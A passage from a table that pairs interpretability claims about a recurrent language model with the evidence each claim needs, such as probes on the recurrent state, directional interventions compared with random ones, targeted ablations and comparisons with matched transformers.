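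| The recurrent state holds something that the residual stream lacks | A probe on $S$, taken before the current token's write, that succeeds where a probe on $x$ fails |
| The model uses the property | A change along the decoded direction that alters the output as predicted, when a random change of the same length doesn't |
| A particular layer or set of coordinates holds the property | A small ablation that does more harm than random ones of the same size and spares unrelated abilities |
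| Recurrence explains the result | A difference from a matched transformer that recurs across several pairs of models |
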